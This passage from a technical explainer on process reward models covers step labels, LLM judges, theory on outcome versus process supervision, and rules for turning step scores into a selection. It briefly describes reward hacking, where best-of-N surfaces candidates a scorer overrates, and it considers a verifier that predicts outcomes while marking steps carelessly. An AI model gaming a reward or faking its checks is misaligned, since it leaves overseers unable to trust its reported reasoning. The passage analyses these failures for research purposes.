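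Step scores can cause a further problem when they serve as rewards for training a generator, and not just for choosing between finished solutions. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that adding up value estimates can reward the wrong behaviour. In one case they construct, the best policy under those rewards falls short of the optimal policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. Roughly, a model can collect reward by staying wherever success is likely. Rewarding the change in value from one step to the next, known as the advantage, avoids this flaw. Using the soft labels in the car example, step 2 has an advantage of 5/8 − 8/8 = −0.375 and step 3 has an advantage of 7/8 − 5/8 = +0.25. The negative advantage at step 2 marks the mistake that the hard labels missed, although with eight completions a difference of that size could easily be chance.

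### Judges, agreement and planted errors

A language model can also read the steps and mark them, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. PRISM, for example, gives the judge a solution as numbered steps and prompts it to write one line per step, with a note of at most 12 words and a mark of +1, 0 or −1. Like human labels, judge labels are meant to show whether a step is valid, and they require no completions. However, the judge may accept the same plausible mistakes as the generator.

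Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put 860,000 solutions through both methods, with eight completions per step for the Monte Carlo labels and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They then kept only the solutions for which the two methods agreed on the location of the error. About 40% survived. A PRM trained on this remainder was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. (Human labels gave the best results on that test, from a much smaller dataset.)

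Agreement is useful here because the two methods fail for different reasons. A judge can misread a step, whereas a completer can reach the right answer after a bad step or a wrong answer after a good one. If both methods flag the same step, the solution is probably labelled correctly, though the filter probably also favours errors that are easy to locate. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference between hard and soft labels on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million left after filtering. They think noise had hidden the difference.

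Chi and Wang plant errors instead of having to find them. They start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified, change one step, and recompute all the later steps as if the changed one were true. The prover checks that the changed step doesn't follow from what came before it, so they know for certain where the first error is. A language model then turns the result into ordinary prose. However, the errors come from templates and may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. A PRM trained on 20,000 of these examples found errors in mathematical solutions better than the untrained model did, but still poorly.

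The planted errors also provide a clean test of judges. On 100 such solutions of seven to ten steps, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5% of solutions. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. A judge must classify every step up to and including the first error correctly to locate it, so small error rates on single steps accumulate.

### PRMs that write out a check

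The PRMs described so far score each step as soon as they reach its end. A generative PRM, such as ThinkPRM or GenPRM (both from 2025), first writes out a check, perhaps redoing the arithmetic or restating what the step assumes, and then scores the step. Writing the check lets the model spend more computation on a difficult step, as a chain of thought does for a generator, and leaves a text that a person can read. It is also slower than a single pass over the solution.

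The newest work tries to train such a model without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called TIPS. The model reads a candidate, writes a chain of thought about it, marks each step valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards it only for getting that prediction right. The argument is that if predicting the outcome requires tracking whether each step is valid, training will favour chains of thought that do this well, and the step marks will improve as a by-product.

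The argument depends heavily on that "if". A capable model could solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the candidate's, and predict the outcome correctly without examining the steps. Its step marks could then be careless, because they don't affect the reward. The model is most likely to take this shortcut on problems it finds easy. On problems it can't solve, reading the steps may be the only way to tell whether the candidate's answer is right, so the method could work better there.

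### A solution that fools a PRM

Lightman and colleagues print several wrong solutions that their large PRM accepted. The shortest is for a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one blue, one green, one orange, one red and one violet ball. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. The question is how likely the bags are to have the same contents afterwards. GPT-4 solved this problem in 18.5% of attempts.

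The solution goes as follows:

1. Alice can choose any of 5 balls, and Bob can then choose any of 6, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes.
2. The bags end up the same only if Alice and Bob exchange balls of the same colour.
3. There are five colours, so there are five ways to do this.
4. The probability is 5/30 = 1/6.

The mistake is in the third line, which is step 9 in the wordier original. If Alice hands over a red ball, Bob's bag contains two red balls, and returning either makes the bags match. That gives 5 × 2 = 10 favourable outcomes, so the probability is 10/30, or 1/3.

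The total of 30 counts Bob's six balls as separate objects, so the favourable outcomes must count them separately too. The faulty line instead counts colours, which sounds right and would be correct if the solution did so throughout. To catch the error, a PRM must compare the line with one from several steps earlier and detect that the two count different things. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because 5 × 6 is 30 and 5/30 is 1/6.

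Monte Carlo labeling would probably have flagged this step if the problem had been in a training set. At a success rate of 18.5%, eight completions include at least one correct answer about 80% of the time, so the correct opening lines would usually get a hard label of 1. After the faulty line, most completions would divide 5 by 30, and the label would usually be 0. However, this labeling requires knowing that the answer is 1/3, and a PRM isn't given the answer when it scores a new problem.

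### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which part of a long process caused its result. An ORM has to infer from whole-solution labels which kinds of step lead to failure. Lightman and colleagues believe their PRM performs well because step labels make credit assignment easier. They add that credit assignment is most difficult for an ORM on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and the label "wrong" therefore provides little information.

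A rough calculation shows how much more information step labels can provide. Suppose 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, each solution has ten steps, and the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any step. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label on the final answer provides 0.29 bits on average, while step labels up to the first error provide 3.4 bits, about 12 times as much. If half the solutions were correct, the ratio would be less than three.

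A larger quantity of information doesn't settle how many examples a learner needs, though, and theorists have reached conclusions that appear to conflict. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that learning about early steps from final results can require exponentially many examples. In this analysis, a process has H steps, and the task is to tell from final results alone whether step t was good or bad. Let Δ² measure how different the two possibilities look immediately after step t. Each later step blurs the difference, because a model sometimes recovers from a bad position and sometimes spoils a good one, and at most a fraction η of it survives each time. To keep the total probability of error below ε, the number of results needed is then at least

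n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²),

as long as η^(H−t) · Δ² is no greater than 1.

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end, and doubling the data extends that limit by fewer than seven steps. With η = 0.7, the limit for a million results is about 32 steps. Labels partway through reset the decay, so not every step needs a label. If the limit is 32 steps, a chain of 100 steps needs at least three evenly spaced checkpoints.

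Jia and colleagues had come to a much more encouraging conclusion a year earlier. They assume a fixed set of past solutions, each with only a total reward, which is the sum of unseen rewards for the individual steps. One can fit step rewards so that their sums match the totals, then train on the fitted rewards as if they were real labels. The resulting error in estimating how well a policy π performs is at most proportional to

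H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / |D|),

where |D| is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If everything else stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data requirement by eight. That is expensive but not exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision seen in practice probably reflects the algorithms, and not a basic lack of information in outcomes.

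Much depends on C, which measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there to how often the policy that produced the data did. Emadi says C grows exponentially with the number of steps in long reasoning, which would make the bound of Jia and colleagues exponential too. Jia and colleagues concede something similar for language models. If the state is the entire text so far, as it usually is, covering the states means covering whole solutions. A new model that is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 particular steps is about 14,000 times as likely to write the solution made up of those steps. The result of Jia and colleagues is reassuring only when many different texts count as the same state, for instance because they establish the same facts.

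The form of the reward is a less important difference. Emadi counts a solution as successful only if every step is valid. Jia and colleagues add up rewards, but their framework also allows a single reward at the end for a fully correct solution.

Emadi's theorem is also about whether a particular step was good, while the one from Jia and colleagues is about how well a policy performs overall, so both can hold at once. For example, if a solution is either on track or off track and has a 20% chance of switching at every step, each condition occurs at least 20% of the time. The ratio for states therefore never exceeds 5, however long the solution is. But η is 0.36, and with Δ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, judging a step 20 steps before the end would take about 600 million results. That step has almost no influence on the answer, so a developer who only wants correct answers loses very little by misjudging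 it. An overseer who wants to know whether the step was sound, however, gets practically no help from outcomes. The fitted rewards of Jia and colleagues wouldn't necessarily help either, because an overestimate on one step can cancel an underestimate on another without changing the total.

It is unclear how severe the decay is in real models. Emadi tested the decay rate on synthetic chains with a chosen η, where the formula fitted almost perfectly. Real reward models may also be able to avoid the decay because they read the steps. A model can learn that a certain algebra slip is harmful from solutions in which it occurs near the end, and then recognise it near the beginning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a much smaller gap between outcome and process supervision under its own assumptions. In its analysis, outcome supervision needs about n / ln n times as many examples as process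 supervision for a chain of n steps, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

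## Turning step scores into a choice

A PRM gives a ten-step solution ten scores, but a selector has to rank whole solutions, so some rule must combine the ten scores into one. The selector then either returns the candidate with the highest combined score or takes a vote weighted by the combined scores. Changing how the scores are combined or how the answer is selected can change the answer, even with the same PRM.

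### From step scores to a solution score

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. Another common rule uses the lowest step score, on the reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step. A third, also common, uses the score of the last step. A fourth uses the geometric mean, which is the K-th root of the product for a solution with K steps and removes the effect of length.

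The rules can lead to different choices. In the invented comparison below, solution X has 20 steps, each scored 0.98. Solution Y has five steps, with a doubtful one in the middle.

| Rule | X: 20 steps at 0.98 | Y: four steps at 0.99, one at 0.70 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.668 | 0.672 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.70 | X |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.99 | Y |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.92 | X |

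Y has a slightly higher product than X because each of X's 20 steps lowers its product by 2%. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this slight bias against solutions with more steps. The bias is awkward for an overseer because a solution that shows all its working has more steps than one that skips some.

In their own experiment the rule hardly mattered. They compared the product with the minimum, and also tried counting "neutral" steps as good or as bad. The PRM chose from 1,860 candidates for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, with these accuracies:

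| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst figures differ by four problems out of 500, which is too few to show that one rule is better.

For other PRMs, the method of combining step scores matters more, and the right one depends on what the scores mean. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. It makes little sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, whose scores estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer. If such a PRM gives 0.8 to all ten steps of a solution, its estimate of success is 80% throughout, but the product is 0.11 because multiplying counts the same uncertainty ten times. The last score is the natural choice for these PRMs, since it already takes the whole solution into account.

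The experiments fit this reasoning. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared the three rules for a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels and found that using the last step's score worked best. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that this rule worked much better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels than for those trained on human labels from PRM800K. This is probably because the human labels stop at the first mistake, so the training data has no examples of a tidy last step that follows from an earlier error.

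Using only the last score makes a PRM work like an ORM at selection time. Still, the PRM in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* did better than an ORM, which suggests that step labels can improve what a model learns in training even when selection ignores most of the step scores. Selecting by the minimum score can also amount to judging the outcome, since Zhang and colleagues found that in existing PRMs, a large share of the lowest scores fell on the step that gives the final answer.

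*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also tested the maximum and the ordinary mean. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, because one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum.

Two rules can be about equally accurate and still select different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) kept the candidates and step scores fixed and changed only the rule. With a Qwen PRM and 32 candidates per problem, the product and the geometric mean each solved 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500 they solved 372 and 369. But they chose different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems. In most of those cases both solutions had the correct answer, so the choice between these rules matters mainly to someone who plans to read the reasoning, which would often be different.

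Zheng then replaced one candidate in each pool with a copy of another candidate, with one step deleted, and scored the copy with the PRM. Averaged over seven scoring models and two benchmarks, this changed which candidate was selected 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product rises unless the remaining scores drop. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points in the cleanest comparison and could be due to chance.

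The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. Padding solution Y with 15 trivial steps at 0.99 would raise its geometric mean from 0.92 to 0.97, even though the doubtful step would still be there. Padding cannot raise the minimum, but deleting the worst step can.

### One pool of candidates under four rules

Suppose a generator writes eight candidate solutions to a problem, and each now has a single score. Five end in answer A, which is wrong, with scores of 0.35, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. Two end in the correct answer, B, with scores of 0.90 and 0.80. One ends in C, also wrong, with a score of 0.95.

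Besides a plain vote and best-of-N, the selector can use a weighted vote, which adds up the scores behind each answer and returns

argmax_a Σ_i s_i · 1(a_i = a),

where s_i is the score of candidate i and a_i is its answer. A log-odds vote replaces s_i with ln(s_i / (1 − s_i)), which is zero at a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it.

| Rule | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Choice |
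|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 5 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Best-of-N | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | C |
| Weighted vote | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Log-odds vote | −3.82 | 3.58 | 2.94 | B |

The plain vote fails because the generator keeps making the same mistake. Best-of-N fails because the PRM overrates one candidate and the rule gives B no credit for having two high scores. The weighted vote gets the answer right by a small margin. A ninth candidate ending in A with a score of 0.30 would raise A's total to 1.90 and make A win, even though its low score suggests it is wrong. Under the log-odds vote, the same candidate would lower A's total to −4.67.

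A weighted vote chooses only an answer, but an overseer may want to read a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) therefore return the highest-scoring candidate among those with the winning answer. In this pool, that would be the solution that scored 0.90.

### Why more candidates can make best-of-N worse

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, and the scorer's worst overestimates collect at the top of the ranking. Suppose that for some problem, one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct candidate could. The chance that a pool of N contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Best-of-N fails whenever the pool contains one. In a weighted vote with scores between 0 and 1, such a candidate adds at most 1 to its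 answer's total, so it matters less as the pool grows.

Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Cobbe and colleagues suspected it behind their own scorer's decline beyond about 400 candidates.

The harm should be easiest to see on easy problems. A few samples will usually include a correct solution, so drawing more mainly adds chances to select a wrong one. Lightman and colleagues divided their problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest fifth, their ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates increased, while their PRM's accuracy held steady on the same candidates. Extra candidates helped most on the hardest fifth, because a correct solution may take many attempts to appear.

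Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when accuracy will rise and then fall. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the correct candidates and the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. For large n, the highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly

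μ + σ · √(2 ln n).

The mean is a fixed head start, whereas the contribution of the spread keeps growing with n. If correct candidates score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N improves at first and eventually gets worse. The two maxima draw level at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means are 1 point apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4, it is about 23. So a small change in how much a scorer's ratings of wrong solutions vary can change n* a lot. The formula is approximate, and it gives the point where the maxima cross, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks.

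Yano and colleagues then scored the 10,000-sample pools from Brown and colleagues with six reward models that rate whole responses. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, the combination that leads to a decline. They also tested a rule for stopping sampling early. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, assumes that the higher one represents correct answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. For a reward model with frequent declines, the rule improved accuracy on the affected datasets and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where best-of-N was still improving.

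PRMs can have the same problem, although Lightman and colleagues found theirs robust. In one test in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, an ordinary PRM's best-of-N accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, fell from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 29.5% with 128. The accuracy of a PRM that reads each solution in both directions fell much less, from 47.5% to 44.6%.

### The best weight for each vote

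The log-odds vote in the eight-candidate example has a theoretical basis. Kuang and colleagues asked which answer is most probable given all the candidates and their scores, and proved that under certain assumptions a weighted vote finds it. They assume that:

- The correct answer is one of the m different answers in the pool, and each is equally likely before looking at the evidence.
- Once the correct answer is fixed, the candidates are independent of each other, and each score depends only on its own candidate.
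- The generator gives the correct answer with probability q and divides the remaining probability equally among the m − 1 wrong answers.

To get the weights, suppose for a moment that answer a is correct. Every candidate that ends in a is then correct, and contributes a probability of q · P(s_i | correct). Every other candidate is wrong, and contributes ((1 − q) / (m − 1)) · P(s_i | wrong). Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole pool if a is correct, and the best answer is the one that makes this product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. After dropping the terms that are the same for every answer, each candidate adds a weight to its own answer:

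w_i = log [P(s_i | correct) / P(s_i | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The scorer term compares how common a score is among correct and wrong solutions. It is positive if the score is more common among correct ones and negative if it is more common among wrong ones. The generator term is the same for every candidate, and is positive if the correct answer is more likely than any particular wrong answer. If the scores carry no information, the scorer term is zero, and the rule becomes a plain vote as long as the generator term is positive.

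A low score can count against an answer. Suppose a score of 0.30 is three times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones, so the scorer term is ln(1/3) = −1.10. If the pool has three different answers and q is 0.4, the generator term is ln(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29 and the weight is −0.81, so each further candidate with that score makes its answer less plausible. If the generator is more reliable and q is 0.7, the generator term is 1.54 and the weight is +0.44, so even a candidate with this low score is some evidence for its answer.

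The formula becomes simpler if the scores are calibrated for the problem, meaning that 30% of candidates with a score of 0.30 are correct, and so on. The generator's accuracy then cancels out, and the weight is

w_i = ln(s_i / (1 − s_i)) + ln(m − 1),

which is zero at s_i = 1/m. A candidate counts against its answer when it is less likely to be right than a random pick from the m answers. With two answers this is the log-odds vote with a zero point of 0.5. The eight-candidate pool has three answers, so the zero point is 1/3. The totals become −0.35 for A, 4.97 for B and 3.64 for C, and B still wins.

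Real pools violate the formula's assumptions. Wrong answers often cluster on one popular mistake, as in the generators Althoubi studied, and the formula then gives too much weight to repetition. If the PRM also misses that mistake, the formula counts five candidates containing it as five independent pieces of evidence. The correct answer may also be missing from the pool. Suppose a pool has five candidates for A with the scores above and one for D with a score of 0.05. The log-odds vote picks D, with a total of −2.94 against −3.82 for A, although every candidate for A scored higher. That is reasonable if either A or D must be correct, but otherwise returning no answer might be better.

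### Testing the weights

In practice, q and the two score distributions are unknown for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues fit a weighting function in advance on a small set of problems with known answers. One version estimates each part of the formula directly. Two simpler versions set the weight to s − b or to ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(b / (1 − b)), where b is the score at which the weight is zero, and search for the b that gives the highest accuracy.

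The rules were tested on all 35 combinations of five generators (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) and seven PRMs, using MATH training problems and MATH-500. For each problem, every rule chose from the same candidates with the same scores.

A Qwen PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K had the weakest results of the scorers. In the October 2025 preprint, Kuang and colleagues reported an average accuracy over the five generators of 51.3% for best-of-N with 32 candidates, 55.8% for a plain vote and 56.1% for a weighted vote. Selecting by PRM score alone was 4.5 points less accurate than ignoring the scores, and using them as weights added 0.3 points. The calibrated log-odds vote scored 56.0%, so calibration didn't help.

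The version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 uses a different split of the problems, which makes the figures slightly higher. These are its averages for four of the PRMs on MATH, again with 32 candidates:

| PRM | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Calibrated log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
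| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the PRM. Best-of-N comes last with the weakest PRM but beats both the plain and the weighted vote with Qwen-PRM-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues released. The calibrated vote comes first in every row, by 0.2 points with the weakest PRM and by 1.5 to 3.2 points with the others.

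On average over the 35 pairs, the calibrated log-odds vote matched the accuracy of the ordinary weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. These savings are relative to the weighted vote, whose accuracy levels off as samples are added. With a strong PRM, switching from the weighted vote to best-of-N would achieve part of the improvement without calibration. Calibration takes little computation. Kuang and colleagues estimate that the savings offset the computation spent on the 100 calibration problems for MATH-500 after 127 queries, although the answers to those problems must be known first.

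The fitted zero point b was above zero for every generator, and they also take this as evidence that negative weights are necessary. This is informative for the linear version, because the search could have chosen a negative b. It means little for the log-odds version, because b has to lie between 0 and 1 and some scores will always fall below it.

The weights could be improved. When Kuang and colleagues fitted them to each problem using the true labels of its own candidates, accuracy for the PRMs in the table rose to between 61.7% and 66.5%. A real selector can't use these labels, but the gap suggests that one weighting function doesn't suit every problem. For most PRMs, the estimate of q for a problem was off by more than 0.2 on average. The team tried to train a model to predict the right function for each problem, but failed.

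The same approach works with scores that don't come from a PRM. Kuang and colleagues applied it to the generator's confidence in its own solutions, the signal that CISC uses. On MATH-500, returning the solution with the highest confidence gave only 36.7% accuracy. Plain and confidence-weighted votes both reached 61.3%, and the calibrated log-odds vote reached 62.0%.

### Hybrid votes

A simpler way to combine the two signals is to set a rule in advance for when each should count. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, AAAI 2026) proposes two such rules, both of which use the lowest step score as the solution's score.

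Hybrid majority reward voting returns the most common answer if at least half the candidates agree on it. Otherwise it returns the answer of the highest-scoring candidate. In the eight-candidate pool, five candidates answer A, so the rule returns A without using the PRM scores.

Weighted reward-frequency voting computes each answer's share of the candidates and the average score of the candidates that reach it. It rescales each of these numbers so that the highest value among the answers becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then averages the two. In the same pool, A gets 1 for frequency and 0 for score, while C gets 0 and 1, so both average 0.50. B wins with 0.25 and 0.84, which average 0.55.

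When a pool contains only two answers, one with more votes and the other with a higher average score, rescaling gives each answer a 1 and a 0. Han and colleagues weighted the two numbers equally in their experiments, so the answers tie whether the vote was 5 to 3 or 127 to 1. With unequal weights, the answer that leads on the more heavily weighted number would always win.

They tested the rules with three PRMs on MATH-500 and on 400 GSM-Plus problems, drawing up to 128 candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With every PRM, both rules did better than plain voting and best-of-N, and the reward-frequency rule was usually more robust.

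Their breakdown of MATH-500 shows where the gains come from. All 128 candidates were correct on more than half of the problems, and none were correct on roughly 100, so the choice of selector can matter on at most about 150. Voting reliably found the correct answer when it appeared more than 60 times. When it appeared fewer than 20 times, voting often missed it, while the PRM still recovered some of these answers. The PRM also made mistakes on problems where the vote was right, but the hybrid rules avoided many of these mistakes. Han and colleagues caution that adding the vote may not help, and could do harm, when voting is much worse than the PRM.

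### Does weighting help?

The two best-known early studies of process supervision got different results when they compared weighted voting with best-of-N, which returns the top-scoring candidate. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, report that a weighted vote over 96 candidates on GSM8K lowered the error rate by about 1 percentage point, and by slightly more for generators trained with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from weighted voting with their PRM on MATH.

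The strength of the scorer probably explains much of the difference. Counting candidates helps when it corrects the scorer's mistakes. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues used was already far more accurate than a plain vote, so counting could improve on it less. In Kuang and colleagues' results, switching from best-of-N to a weighted vote gained 4.7 points with the weakest PRM in the table and lost 1 point with the strongest. *SCAN* (2025), which used PRMs with automatic labels, also found that weighted votes did better than best-of-N.

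The problems may matter too. On grade-school problems, a capable generator's most common answer is usually right, so agreement is good evidence. On hard competition problems, the correct answer may be rare, and adding up scores can favor a popular wrong answer because its many mediocre candidates have a higher total. Neither study varied the scorer and the problems separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

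As Uesato and colleagues point out, weighted votes, like plain votes, need answers that can be matched across samples. For proofs and essays, that usually leaves best-of-N, where other candidates can't outvote a bad solution that the scorer rates highly.

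## The first comparisons on mathematics benchmarks

Between 2022 and 2024, four research teams compared voting with learned scorers whose training included labels on individual steps. In each comparison, the best system used a scorer. It is harder to tell how much the step labels contributed, because scorers trained with and without them usually differed in other ways.

### A small scorer and automatic step labels

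In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 solutions per problem from three OpenAI models. They then trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier far smaller than the generators, on solutions to 1,000 problems to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. The accuracies on GSM8K were as follows:

| Generator | Plain vote | Highest-scoring solution | Weighted vote |
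|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

Used alone, the scorer beat the vote by almost six points with the weakest generator but lost to it by 14 points with the strongest, probably because a small classifier can recognise a weak model's clumsy errors but not a strong model's subtler ones. Its scores still helped as weights on the votes, but with code-davinci-002 they added less than varying the prompts did. Drawing 20 solutions from each of five prompts, instead of 100 from one, raised the accuracy of the unweighted vote from 76.7% to 80.0%.

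The scorers in the table learned from whole-solution labels. Li and colleagues also produced step labels without human readers, using a program that compares intermediate results. If the correct solutions to a problem have the intermediate results 7, 9 and 18, and a wrong solution reaches 8 instead, the program labels that step and everything after it as wrong. Training on these labels as well changed the weighted vote's accuracy from 30.6% to 30.9%, from 68.9% to 70.2%, and from 82.3% to 81.5%. The labels are crude because a sound but unusual step counts as an error, so the small effect is weak evidence of what careful step labels could do.

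### Grade-school problems: two scorers nearly tie

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision, using human labels on the steps. Their generator was a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions, and both scorers were the same size. The generator produced 96 candidate solutions for each of 1,319 test problems.

The ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems, roughly 680,000 in all. A program graded each solution by its final answer. The PRM was trained on only 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that gave incorrect information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct answer. Every earlier step got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". This produced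 9,856 step labels.

| Selector | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| None (one greedy solution) | 41.1% |
| Plain vote | 22.3% |
| Vote weighted by the ORM | 14.8% |
| Vote weighted by the PRM | 14.1% |

Both scorers eliminated about a third of the errors that remained after voting. They differ by nine problems out of 1,319, too few to rank them with any confidence. Both were combined with voting, but that accounts for only about one point of their lead over voting alone.

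The near-tie is hard to interpret because of how the PRM was trained. Uesato and colleagues had so few human labels that they started the PRM from the ORM's parameters and trained it further at a low learning rate, so some similarity between the two was to be expected. But they used all their human labels on training problems that the vote had got wrong, so the PRM was trained on the cases where a scorer is most needed. When they replaced the human labels with automatic ones like those of Li and colleagues, the error rate was 15.9%, slightly worse than with the ORM.

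The ORM had also learned something close to step checking. On a validation set, its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. In a wrong solution that starts well, the ORM's training labels mark even the good early steps as wrong, yet the ORM tended to rate them as good. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

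Their other generators show how the value of a scorer changed as the generator improved. These are the shares of wrong final answers for three of them:

| Generator | Greedy solution | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | 54.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained further with the PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

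The weighted vote's advantage over the plain vote shrank from 13.6 points to 8.2 and then to 4.7. The generator in the last row had already been trained on the PRM's scores, so the same PRM had less to correct when choosing among its solutions.

A system can also use the scores to decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of problems on which the selected solution scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining the lowest-scoring half reduced it to 1.5%. For someone who relies on the answers, this may matter more than the choice between an ORM and a PRM.

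These results did not carry over well to harder material. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which the models had not trained on, every system got between 60% and 70% of the problems wrong, with no visible pattern by type of supervision. Uesato and colleagues also counted wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, and the type of supervision mattered more there.

### Competition problems: the PRM pulls ahead

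Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They fine-tuned the generator and both scorers from the GPT-4 base model, after training it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. The generator produced 1,860 candidates for each MATH-500 problem. Selection was by best-of-N, without the voting used in the earlier study.

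| Selector | Solved, from 1,860 candidates |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 69.6% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| PRM | 78.2% |

The PRM solved 43 more problems than the vote and 29 more than the ORM. It led at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as that number increased. It also beat the ORM in all five difficulty groups, so the result doesn't depend on a few very hard problems.

This is clear evidence that, with these candidates, a good scorer found correct answers that the vote missed. It is weaker evidence that step labels are better than outcome labels, because the two scorers learned from different solutions.

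- The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, or about 1.2 million if every one of the 12,000 training problems is included. The PRM's had 75,000.
- The PRM's solutions were mostly the convincing wrong ones chosen for labelling, and only 14.2% ended in a correct answer.
- People had checked the PRM's solutions line by line, whereas a program had marked the ORM's by their final answers, including any that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

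Some of these differences favour the ORM and others the PRM. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would not have been a fair test either, since an ORM trained on mostly wrong answers would overestimate how common they are. Lightman and colleagues tried adding those solutions to the ORM's random ones, but this didn't improve it. They describe each training set as their best attempt with that form of supervision, so the table compares two complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

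### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

To isolate that effect, they trained much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The large PRM then replaced the human labellers, which made it affordable to label every solution in several ways. It counted a step as wrong if it gave the label "negative" a probability above 20%. They set this threshold low because the large PRM tended to score steps slightly too high.

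They trained three scorers on each set of solutions. The table gives the labels each scorer would receive for two invented solutions. Both go wrong at step 6, but the second still reaches the right answer.

| Scorer | Label if the final answer is wrong | Label if the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
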